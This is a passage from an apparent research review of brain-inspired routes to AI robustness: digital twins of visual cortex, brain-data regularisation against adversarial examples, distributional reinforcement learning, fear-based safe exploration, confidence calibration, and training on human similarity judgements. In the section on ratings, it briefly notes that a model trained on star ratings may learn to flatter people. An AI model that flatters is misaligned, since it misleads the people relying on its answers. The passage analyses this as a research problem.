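Mineault and colleagues extended the curves and projected that a twin would explain 80% of the variance after 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later area whose neurons respond to more complex shapes. A single electrode session is too short for V4, so the recordings would have to span several days. The projections are optimistic in one respect, because the studies mostly tested their twins on the same sort of pictures used to train them. The law therefore describes familiar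 inputs and may not hold for adversarial ones.

The law also doesn't separate readouts from cores, which scale differently. A poor core limits the whole twin. If the core captures 70% of what drives a neuron, recording more from that neuron can't raise the explained variance above 70%. Mineault and colleagues therefore fitted separate curves for the two parts, using one mouse dataset from Konstantin-Klemens Lurz and colleagues. The slope *a* was 1.13 for readouts and 0.15 for cores.

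The slopes determine how much more data is needed to go from 50% to 80%. The function σ equals 0.5 when its input is 0, and 0.8 when its input is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. So *a* times the logarithm of the factor by which the data grows must equal 1.386. That factor depends heavily on the base of the logarithm, which Mineault and colleagues do not state. But their appendix derives the same curve for a simple linear model, in which the explained variance is *N*/(*N* + *K*) for *N* observations and a constant *K*. That expression equals σ(log *N* − log *K*) only with natural logarithms, so the natural logarithm is the sensible reading.

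| Part of the twin | Slope | Extra data needed to go from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | 1.13 | 4^(1/1.13), or about 3.4 times as much |
| Core | 0.15 | 4^(1/0.15), or about 10,000 times as much |

With base-10 logarithms, the factors would be about 17 and 1.7 billion. The core's requirement is easier to meet than it looks, because its data are measured as recording time multiplied by the number of neurons. A hundred times as many neurons, each recorded for a hundred times as long, would be enough, and researchers can pool neurons across animals. The estimate is also sensitive to the slope. If the true slope were 0.2 instead of 0.15, which a fit to a single dataset cannot rule out, the factor would drop to about 1,000.

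Reported accuracies also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for noise. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variance explained, so the 0.65 in their comparison on natural videos corresponds to about 42%. Their twins did somewhat better in some cases. For a mouse whose cortex other researchers later mapped synapse by synapse, the median correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.76, or about 34% to 58% of the variance.

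Researchers also leave out the neurons they cannot predict. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which describes twins for macaques, kept only neurons with a correlation above 0.4. That left 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* used a much smaller network of four convolutional layers for mouse V1, and analysed only the 14,504 of 29,608 neurons that responded reliably to repeated pictures. Dropping unreliable neurons is reasonable when studying the others, but a twin that predicts half the cells in an area well is not yet a model of the area.

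A twin can also predict the neurons well without working as they do. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) argues that accurate predictions don't show how a twin of mouse V1 represents pictures internally. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the model of Wang and colleagues and found that it processes stimuli differently from the mouse, which makes it only a "partial digital twin". This matters for robustness because two systems can agree on every ordinary picture and still disagree on an adversarial one, just as the head shape and the texture both predicted "dog" until somebody tampered with the texture.

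### Passing robustness from cortex to classifier

The direct test would be to train a large network only to imitate neurons and then attack it. When Mineault and colleagues wrote the roadmap, they knew of nobody who had done this. Researchers had instead added brain recordings to the training of ordinary image classifiers, which Mineault and colleagues call neural data augmentation.

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice. They chose mice because genetic tools make such large recordings possible, even though mice see less well than primates. Each mouse viewed 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each. The team wanted to know which photographs evoked similar neural responses, but similarities measured from single viewings were very noisy. Their correlation with more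 reliable measurements from repeated viewings was only 0.39.

They solved this with a twin. They trained a small network to predict the neurons, then calculated similarities from its predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.73. With 5,000 photographs, this gave them about 12.5 million pairs. Finally, they trained a standard classifier on two goals at once, with a number α to set the balance between them:

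total error = classification error + α × similarity error

The similarity error increased when two photographs were more or less alike in the classifier's representations than in the mouse's neural responses. With the strongest random noise, the classifier trained with the mouse data labelled about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for one trained without it. The mouse data slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

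The controls make this one of the more convincing studies. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on shuffled similarities and another on similarities from an artificial network. Both resisted noise better than the plain classifier, but neither matched the one trained on mouse data. The mouse data therefore accounted for only part of the gain, and the rest came from having a second training goal. Similarities from the raw recordings did not help as much, which suggests the twin was essential. The team also reported better resistance to adversarial attacks, though random noise is much easier to resist than an attacker who searches for weaknesses.

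Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues (2020) built VOneNet, which places a fixed imitation of V1 in front of an ordinary classifier, so that only the layers behind the imitation learn from data. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), the imitation starts with a bank of filters that each respond to stripes of a certain width and angle. The designers draw the widths and angles at random from the range measured in real neurons. Half the channels imitate simple cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position, and half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The front end then adds random variation like that of real neurons.

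*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared two front ends of striped filters, one following the measured statistics of V1 and the other spread evenly over the possible values. The evenly spread filters reduced robustness to corrupted pictures by 8.72% in relative terms, so biological accuracy helped modestly, but the comparison did not involve attacks. According to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters for the finest stripes made VOneNet better with blurred pictures but worse against attackers who could see inside the network.

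Shahd Safarani and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons as a second task. According to the survey, the classifier then focused more on the important regions of a picture. In 2022, Dapello and colleagues trained a classifier to match the inferior temporal cortex (IT), at the other end of the visual system, where neurons respond to whole objects.

The gains below come from the roadmap. The figure for Li and colleagues is for one particular level of noise.

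| Study | Neurons recorded | Test | Gain in accuracy over an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 8,000 in mouse V1 | Random noise | 22.5% |
| Dapello, Marques and colleagues (VOneNet) | 102 in macaque V1 | Strong PGD attack | 18.1% to 37.1%, depending on the network |
| Safarani and colleagues | 458 in macaque V1 | Distorted pictures | 9.0% |
| Dapello and colleagues (2022) | 188 in macaque IT | Weak PGD attack | 9.6% to 20.9%, depending on the pictures and the attack |

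These are large gains from small amounts of brain data, but an undefended network is a very weak baseline. Almost any method that makes a classifier depend less on faint textures will beat it. Someone who needs a safe classifier would start from adversarial training, and Mineault and colleagues point out that most of these studies didn't compare their results against it.

Some of the attacks were also very weak. In the IT study, one kind of attack could change each pixel by at most 0.001 or 0.002, depending on the picture set. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter or half of one brightness step, less than an ordinary image file can record. The networks that Reznik and colleagues used had to withstand changes of four steps. The accuracies are not comparable because the picture sets differ, but resistance to a quarter-step change is little evidence of resistance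 to a four-step change.

Random variation inside a network makes its robustness even harder to test fairly. PGD calculates which way to change each pixel, and randomness can make that calculation less accurate without removing the underlying weakness. A defence may then look strong against PGD but fail against another attack. VOneNet's gains may still be real, but researchers should test such designs with attacks that average over the randomness or use only the network's outputs.

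### Brain data against adversarial training

Mineault and colleagues tried to make the missing comparison in their teacher-student simulations, with the teacher network standing in for a brain. They used MNIST-1D, a set of computer-generated signals that stand for digits, each only 40 numbers long. They made the teacher robust through adversarial training, and then trained students with the same design on clean examples. Some students learned only the teacher's labels. Others also learned to match the teacher's internal similarities, as Li and colleagues had done with mice. With the smallest training set, the results under attack were:

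| Training of the student | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's similarities | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher closed most of the gap without using any adversarial examples. But adversarial training still worked better, and combining the two added at most 1 percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that doubling the computing power for adversarial training could produce a similar improvement.

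The simulation was also easier than working with real brain data would be. The student had the same design as its teacher, whereas a classifier's design is very different from that of a monkey's cortex. The teacher had been built to be robust in exactly the sense that the test measured, and the researchers could read its activity perfectly. When they repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures and added noise of 5% or 10% to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and then disappeared. Real neurons' responses to the same picture vary a great deal from one viewing to the next. A twin can remove much of that noise, so twins may be most useful for cleaning up recordings.

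Neither the mice nor the simulated teacher saw an adversarial picture during the student's training, so it is puzzling that clean examples help at all. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. In the model, an input has many dimensions, and the recorded neurons respond to only a few of them. If the task depends on roughly the same few, the recordings show which dimensions a learner can safely ignore. With plenty of data, the recordings help only in the dimensions that the brain doesn't respond to. This fits the idea of non-robust features well, because a robust classifier should also ignore a texture that the brain ignores.

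Lewis and colleagues measure the value of brain data by the number of extra labelled examples that would improve the learner equally. With unlimited data of both kinds, the value approaches

*s*²(*D* − *d*)² / (*D* *m*²)

where *s*² is the amount of noise in the labels, *D* is the number of input dimensions, *d* is the number that the recorded neurons respond to, and *m* measures how much of the task depends on features missing from the recordings. Take *s*² = 1, *D* = 100 and *d* = 10. If *m* is 0.05, the brain data are worth 32,400 labelled examples. If *m* is 0.5, they are worth 324. So a tenfold worse match between brain and task makes the recordings worth a hundredth as much, which is a reason to doubt that mouse recordings will do much for a classifier meant to recognise what people recognise.

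The value of brain data has an upper limit, so the data matter less as labelled examples accumulate. This makes them less useful for image recognition, where labels are easy to get. The model also shows that, for some adversarial inputs, a learner does worse with brain data than without them. The model assumes linear relationships and idealised noise, so it cannot predict what will happen in a real network. But it gives experimenters good reason to test against adversarial attacks rather than assume that better accuracy under random noise will carry over to them.

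Lewis and colleagues also suspect that some reported gains have little to do with the brain. Adding noise during training or blurring pictures can improve robustness too, and brain recordings may sometimes just have the same effect as these simple tricks. In their model, even recordings unrelated to the task help slightly. The shuffled recordings in the study by Li and colleagues help guard against wrongly crediting the brain data for such gains. A classifier trained on blurred pictures would be another useful and easy control.

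### How robust are brains themselves?

All these methods assume that the brain is robust in ways worth copying. Most of the changes that fool an undefended network don't fool people. But Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) reported adversarial examples that fooled both computers and people who saw them only briefly. Part of human robustness may therefore come from looking longer, and a digital twin that predicts only the first response to a still picture would miss that part.

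Chong Guo, Michael Lee and colleagues (2022) compared monkeys' neurons with adversarially trained networks and concluded that the networks' representations "may already be as robust" as the neurons'. If so, a classifier that copied those neurons perfectly would be little more robust than an adversarially trained one. Whatever makes people harder to fool would have to come from something else, perhaps how the brain combines many neurons or later stages of processing.

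Researchers have also used robust networks to design pictures that influence brains. Reznik and colleagues cite 2023 work by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, in which such pictures changed what people reported seeing, and later work in which they changed the activity of monkeys' neurons. A 2026 study by Jacob Prince and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks give stronger control over neurons than undefended ones. So adversarial training, the defence that competes with brain data, already makes networks more like brains in some respects. The results also show that primates are susceptible to pictures designed by a computer.

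Although people and robust networks share weaknesses, they may draw the line between categories in different places. Reznik and colleagues tested this by searching for pictures that two robust classifiers labelled differently, such as one that the first confidently labelled "lion" and the second "golden retriever". An image generator kept the pictures reasonably natural. An evolutionary search proposed 22 candidates in each round and moved towards those that divided the classifiers most sharply. The search needed only the classifiers' answers, so it would have worked even if a defence had hidden the information that PGD relies on. The team made 1,008 pictures this way, and 60 people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

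On pictures designed to make two networks disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50% because of the test's design, since exactly one of the two networks agrees with whichever label a person picks. A network that classified the pictures more as people do could still have scored far above the rest, but none did.

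Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures and so were not subject to that constraint. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller for everyday photographs, because these pictures were chosen to make robust networks disagree. But it still shows that a network can resist small changes to a picture and yet draw the boundary between a lion and a dog where people would not.

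Brain data may be more useful here than as a competitor to adversarial training. An adversarially trained network learns to give the same answer after a small change to a picture, but that training doesn't determine what the answer should be for a picture halfway between two animals. Brain recordings and people's judgements of which pictures look alike contain some information about that. Researchers can use the 10,080 judgements that Reznik and colleagues collected to check whether a brain-trained classifier has moved closer to human sight.

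## Exploring safely and knowing when one is uncertain

Unlike a classifier that mislabels a picture, a robot that drives off a staircase may not be able to try again. Mineault and colleagues therefore also count exploring unfamiliar surroundings safely and keeping track of one's own uncertainty as parts of robustness. Animals need both abilities because they have to look for food before they know where the dangers are. Much of what neuroscientists know about how animals do this comes from studying reward, and the leading theory of how the brain processes reward came from AI research.

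### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

In temporal-difference learning, a learner corrects its predictions at every step instead of waiting for the final outcome. It does so with an error, δ:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the value the learner predicted for the situation it just left, *r* is the reward it received on the way, and *V*(*s*′) is the value it predicts for the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

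Suppose a mouse smells an odour with a predicted value of 6. No water arrives, but a light comes on that has a predicted value of 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 6 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the odour rises by 0.3 to 6.3 before the mouse has drunk anything. Over many trials, the earliest sign of a reward or danger comes to predict it.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like δ. As *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) summarises the classic findings, they fire more when a reward is better than expected, keep firing at about the same rate when it is as expected, and slow down or pause when an expected reward fails to arrive.

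Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. Instead of giving mice water after an odour, they used a pulse of light to activate dopamine fibres. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a group of neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, gradually began to respond to the odour. When the researchers activated these neurons directly, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet. The delayed inhibition subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, which is roughly γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*). Untrained mice had the same response, so the circuit seems to exist before learning.

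The finding strengthens the theory but does not settle it. The team measured changes in the animals' facial expressions rather than their choices, and the results do not rule out a rival account in which dopamine signals whether one event caused another. The results also do not solve the harder problem of inferring the brain's reward functions, which determine what counts as a reward.

### From one prediction to many

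A single value is a poor guide to danger because it is an average. A guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same value. Distributional reinforcement learning keeps many predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic. Its only change to the ordinary method is to give each unit two learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones.

Take a unit that predicts *V* for the even chance of 0 or 10. Half the time the reward is 10, and the prediction rises by α⁺(10 − *V*). The other half, the reward is 0, and it falls by α⁻*V*. The prediction stops drifting when the two balance:

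α⁺(10 − *V*) = α⁻*V*, so *V* = 10α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻)

A unit settles at 5, the average, if its rates are equal, at 1 if α⁻ is nine times α⁺, and at 9 if α⁺ is nine times α⁻. Statisticians call these values expectiles, and *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* proves that this kind of learning converges on them in general. The table applies the same balance to three options that all average 5.

| Option | Pessimistic unit (α⁻ = 9α⁺) | Neutral unit | Optimistic unit (α⁺ = 9α⁻) |
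|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for certain | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 or 10 at even odds | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 with 90% probability, −40 with 10% | −15 | 5 | 9.4 |

The three units' predictions together distinguish the options, even though the neutral unit's prediction is the same for each. With more units, the predictions show the shape of the whole distribution.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested whether dopamine neurons work this way. They analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If every neuron used the average as its reference, all of them would switch from slowing down to speeding up at the same amount, but the neurons switched at different amounts. When the mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above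 their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. Noise could not explain the difference, because each neuron's switching point in one half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half (correlation 0.58).

The neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones also tended to switch at larger rewards, as the formula predicts. In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. Ten of 31 neurons responded optimistically to the 50% odour and nine pessimistically, whereas chance alone would have produced about three such neurons in total. The samples were small, and most animals had too few recorded neurons to analyse separately, but the mouse with the most recorded neurons showed the same pattern.

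Later work extended the result beyond dopamine neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes a similar range of predictions in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, studied two types of neuron in the mouse striatum, D1 and D2. According to the team's account for Harvard's Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology, D1 neurons carry the optimistic predictions and D2 neurons the pessimistic ones. Raising or lowering the activity of either type changed the animals' behaviour as the model predicted. This is stronger evidence that the brain uses these predictions than a correlation would be.

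### Acting on the low end

An agent with a set of predictions can be cautious by choosing the option with the best pessimistic prediction. In the table, it would take the certain 5. Engineers often use a related measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. For the third option, the worst tenth averages −40. This kind of caution can reduce the average reward. An agent that followed the pessimistic unit would prefer a certain 2 to the even chance of 0 or 10, giving up 3 points on average.

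Distributional learning does not by itself make an agent cautious. Dabney and colleagues note that it can double or more than double the performance of deep learning systems, partly because the network learns better representations. This improves capability, but the usual versions still pick the action with the highest average predicted reward, so a designer who wants caution has to make the agent use the low end of the predicted distribution.

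The method also fails to cover outcomes the agent has never sampled, because the spread of the predictions measures how much the outcomes have varied so far, not how little the agent knows. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 but causes a disaster once in 1,000 tries on average. After 500 tries, there is a 61% chance that the agent has not met the disaster (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If it hasn't, every unit, however pessimistic, will predict a reward at or near 10, and the action will look as safe as one with a guaranteed reward.

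Designers can train several learners on different parts of the agent's experience and treat disagreement among their predictions as a warning. This helps in unfamiliar situations, but it can miss a danger that appears in none of the training data, because the predictions may still agree. Animals inherit some of their fears, which can protect them from dangers they have never experienced, such as falling off a cliff.

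### A separate memory for punishment

Most AI agents treat punishment as negative reward, so a large enough gain cancels any harm. The brain appears to have partly separate systems for reward and punishment. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) built an algorithm called MaxPain to test whether this separation has a computational advantage.

MaxPain learns two sets of values, one for rewards and one for punishments, and weighs both when choosing actions. It calculates the reward values as if the agent will take the best action at the next step, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the punishment values as if it will take the worst. Suppose a path runs along a pit, and falling in gives a punishment of −10. If MaxPain calculated punishment values using the best next action, stepping up to the edge would have a value of 0, because the agent could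 always step back. With the worst next action and a discount factor γ of 0.9, stepping up to the edge has a value of −9, and the step before that −8.1. Because the negative values extend outwards from the pit, the agent starts to keep its distance before it reaches the edge.

Elfwing and Seymour tried this in a grid world and in a version of the mountain-car problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. MaxPain explored much more safely early in learning. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) confirmed in small simulations that punishments spread poorly under the usual best-action rule and well under the worst-action rule.

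In *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) let the reward and punishment systems influence each other during learning. They tested the new method on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes. The robot earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. A standard deep Q-network, which learns from a single reward, took the longest routes and collided most. The new method had steadier collision rates than their 2024 algorithm but learned slightly more slowly at first. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers tuned its main settings for these experiments but took the other methods' settings from earlier work.

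All these agents learn about a punishment by receiving it. Wang and Uchibe contrast this with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent failures by giving the agent explicit limits. Learning from failure is acceptable when the agent only bumps into a wall, but an engineer would also want explicit limits for the staircase.

### How much fear is useful

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, modelled the separate system as Pavlovian fear. A Pavlovian system learns which situations predict pain and triggers a built-in response, here withdrawal. An instrumental system learns which actions pay off. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of fear:

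score of an action = (1 − ω) × instrumental value + ω × fear bias

Suppose approaching has an instrumental value of 4 and withdrawing 1, and fear adds a bias of 5 towards withdrawing. With ω at 0.1, approaching scores higher, 3.6 to 1.4. With ω at 0.5, withdrawing scores higher, 3 to 2.

The team ran the model in a grid world with a goal worth 1 and painful squares worth −0.1. Of three fixed values of the weight ω, 0.5 gave the least pain over 1,000 episodes, but the agent needed more steps than with 0.1. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures because it avoided pain so strongly that it lost track of the goal and kept wandering. The team then let ω rise and fall with the average size of recent prediction errors, a rough measure of uncertainty. This agent was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and much faster. It began cautiously and became less cautious as it learned, although ω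 levelled off at 0.42 because one move in ten went astray at random.

In one experiment, a T-shaped maze had a reward of 0.1 in its left arm and a reward of 1 in its right arm, behind a patch that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better. An agent without fear visited both arms about equally, while an agent with constant fear kept to the left and learned little about the larger reward. Avoiding the patch is the right choice for a robot that might not survive it, but a poor one if the patch would only scratch it.

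The researchers tested whether people adjust their fear in this way by having 28 volunteers touch or withdraw from jellyfish in virtual reality, with electric shocks for wrong choices. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the shocks came half the time whatever the person did. Halfway through, the shocks from those two kinds became controllable, and the right choice avoided them 80% of the time. A model with a flexible ω fitted the choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed ω.

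This support is modest, because direct tests on the volunteers' behaviour found no significant effect and the evidence comes only from comparing models. Uncertainty only fell during the experiment, so a model in which fear simply faded with practice might have fitted just as well. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would make some jellyfish less predictable over time. They also accept that an ordinary learner that is more sensitive to punishment might behave similarly, so engineers may not need a separate fear system to get the benefit.

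### When avoidance stops learning

Avoidance can sustain itself, because an agent that stays away from a danger never finds out when the danger has gone. *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli and the temporal dynamics of its decision process* (2022) describes people who gave up rewards to avoid a cue they had learned to fear. They avoided it less as the task went on and when the reward was high, but many still avoided it at the end, after 324 trials in which nothing unpleasant had happened.

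Mahajan and colleagues connect this with chronic pain and anxiety. A person whose back once hurt may avoid moving, and so never discover that moving no longer hurts. On their account, the problem may be less the amount of fear than a failure to reduce it when the surroundings become predictable. They suggest that treatment should help patients tell what they can control from what they can't, which clinical studies could test.

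Losing the optimistic predictions could have a similar effect. In simulations, *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (2025) removed optimistic units from a distributional learner, which produced low mood, weaker responses to reward and an aversion to risk. The theory's most speculative claim is that depression affects optimistic neurons more than others. Even so, the simulations give engineers a reason not to make an agent cautious by deleting everything but its worst-case predictions.

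The flexible agent has the opposite weakness. Its caution depends on recent surprises, so it becomes less cautious after a long quiet period, even if the danger is still present but rare. Prediction errors also don't distinguish random outcomes from those the agent hasn't learned about yet, and only the latter are a reason to explore further.

### Measuring confidence

Psychologists measure how well people know their own uncertainty by asking them to rate their confidence after each answer, or by letting them bet on their answers or decline to answer. They then check calibration, which is whether confidence matches the success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They also check discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

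Confidence ratings can be well calibrated but poor at discriminating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Imagine that Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Anna says "70%" every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings don't help anyone find her mistakes. Ben says "99%" for 60 questions and gets 57 right, then "80%" for the other 40 and gets 13 right. He is badly overconfident, yet a supervisor who checked only those 40 answers would catch 27 of his 30 mistakes. A common score for discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Anna scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Ben scores about 0.86.

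Researchers can score a language model in the same way. They can ask it for a percentage, read the probability it assigns to its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give different results, because a model learns phrases like "I am 90% sure" from human text, and the percentage it states may not reflect its computation. A good score on familiar questions also doesn't guarantee a good score on unfamiliar ones, just as 500 safe tries don't rule out a disaster.

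Scoring rules affect confidence too. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training or selecting models on such tests therefore encourages guessing. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The penalty should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so a system that answers trivia and one that controls a robot near a staircase should have different thresholds for stopping to ask.

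## Training AI on human similarity judgements and brain recordings

Scoring rules and most AI training methods reward a system for its answers. But two systems can give the same answers for different reasons and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose training AI on richer human data, including brain recordings, that contain some information about how people reach an answer. So far, training on human similarity judgements has made image models somewhat more robust. Training on brain scans has made speech and language models better at language tasks, but those studies did not test whether the models became safer.

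### What labels and ratings leave open

ImageNet's 1,000 categories include 90 breeds of dog. Training on its labels teaches a network to distinguish breeds of terrier, but the labels don't indicate that a lizard has more in common with a dog than with a leaf. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that a standard classifier placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, which share their colours, textures or backgrounds. This is harmless when the network only has to name lizards, but it can cause errors if someone later uses a picture of a lizard as the network's only example of an animal.

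Ratings have a similar gap. If a person gives a chatbot's reply four stars, the developer does not learn whether she liked it because it was accurate or because it flattered her. A model trained on many such ratings may learn to be accurate, to flatter, or both.

One remedy is process supervision, which trains a model on how an answer is reached as well as on the answer. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick works for 26/65 but turns 36/64 into 3/4 instead of 9/16. A teacher who marks only final answers will reward the trick twice before it fails, but would catch it the first time by marking the working.

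Feedback on each step has improved the mathematical reasoning of language models, but good feedback of this kind is slow and expensive to collect. For some judgements, people cannot even describe the steps. A driver, for example, may brake before she can say what alarmed her. Mineault and colleagues hope that brain recordings could supply the missing information. Similarity judgements are a more modest substitute. They are still answers rather than steps, but they describe how things relate to each other, so training on them restricts how a model can arrange its representations.

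### Learning from the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to the colour and texture of the background.

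To turn such a choice into a training signal, researchers calculate the similarity *s* between the model's representations of each pair of pictures. They then convert the three similarities into probabilities:

P(fox and cat belong together) = exp(*s* of fox and cat) / sum of exp(*s*) over all three pairs

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the pair the person left together. Suppose the person left fox and cat together, and the model's similarities are 1 for fox and cat, 2 for fox and starfish, and 0 for cat and starfish. The model gives the person's choice a probability of 2.72/(2.72 + 7.39 + 1) ≈ 0.24, and the loss is about 1.4. If training raises the similarity of fox and cat to 3 and lowers that of fox and starfish to 1, the probability rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17.

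People often disagree about the odd one out, so Muttenthaler's team used a softer version. They estimated how likely people were to choose each picture and trained the model to match those probabilities. If 80% of people would choose the starfish, the loss is lowest when the model also gives it a probability of 80%, so training doesn't reward the model for being more certain than people are.

The human data came from a public collection called THINGS, which holds 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. They cover only 1,854 pictures, though, and Lampinen and Greff explain that large vision models trained directly on so few pictures quickly overfit and forget earlier skills. The team got around this in three steps:

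1. They took a large model called SigLIP, which had learned from pictures with captions, and froze it. On top they trained a single linear transformation of its representations to match the human judgements. A penalty kept the transformation simple, so that pictures which were close neighbours before mostly stayed so. This "teacher" then agreed with people on 61.7% of THINGS triplets, up from 44.2%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%.
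2. They sorted ImageNet's pictures into clusters using the teacher's representations, and drew 10 million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied the probabilities that people would otherwise have had to supply.
3. They trained other vision models, the "students", to match the teacher's probabilities. A second penalty discouraged each student from moving far from its original settings.

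The students thus learned from the human judgements only through the teacher, and people had never judged most of the training pictures.

### What the judgements improved

To test the students, the team collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. The hardest triplets for the original models contained three pictures from broadly different categories. The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority of people on these triplets. The middle column is a control in which the students copied SigLIP *before* it had learned from human judgements.

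| Student model | Original | Copied the teacher without human judgements | Copied the teacher with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 40.1% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| Medium classifier | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| Large classifier | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| DINOv2, trained on unlabelled pictures | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

For the medium classifier, copying a better model accounts for about 20 of the 32 points gained, and the human judgements account for the rest. For DINOv2, copying alone lowered its score, so the improvement depended on the human judgements. All the students ended above 61.9%, the rate at which one person agreed with the majority of the others. This is possible because the students had learned to predict typical answers, while each person's answers include quirks that the majority answer leaves out.

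Training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. People take longer over hard triplets, but the original models' uncertainty on these broad comparisons was almost unrelated to people's response times. After training, the correlation was about 0.5. A model that is uncertain where people are uncertain is easier to supervise, although slow human answers only roughly indicate where mistakes are likely.

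The models also got better at tasks other than agreeing with people, which matters more for safety. In one test, the team gave each model a single labelled example per category and had it classify the rest. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of pet images. Another test used different subgroups of the same category for training and testing. For example, a model trained to label Dalmatians and schnauzers as "dog" was tested on poodles and German shepherds. Every model improved on all four versions of this test.

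On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that people recognise but models tend to get wrong, the training improved accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. The medium classifier still got only 15.2% right, whereas CLIP, a model trained on a large set of captioned pictures, scored 50% in an earlier survey without any similarity judgements. Averaged over several sets of unusual and corrupted pictures, the method did about as well as adversarial training. That is a useful result for a method with another purpose, but these pictures don't include the kind of attacks that adversarial training is designed to resist.

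The gains also shrank as the starting model got better. After the training, SigLIP did slightly worse on corrupted pictures and on drawings and sculptures, and its successor SigLIP2 gained nothing or lost a little on the unusual picture sets. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using a stronger teacher. They also warn that similarity depends on context and may vary between cultures, and that human judgement is too flawed for perfect agreement with it to be desirable.

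### Tuning speech models on brain scans

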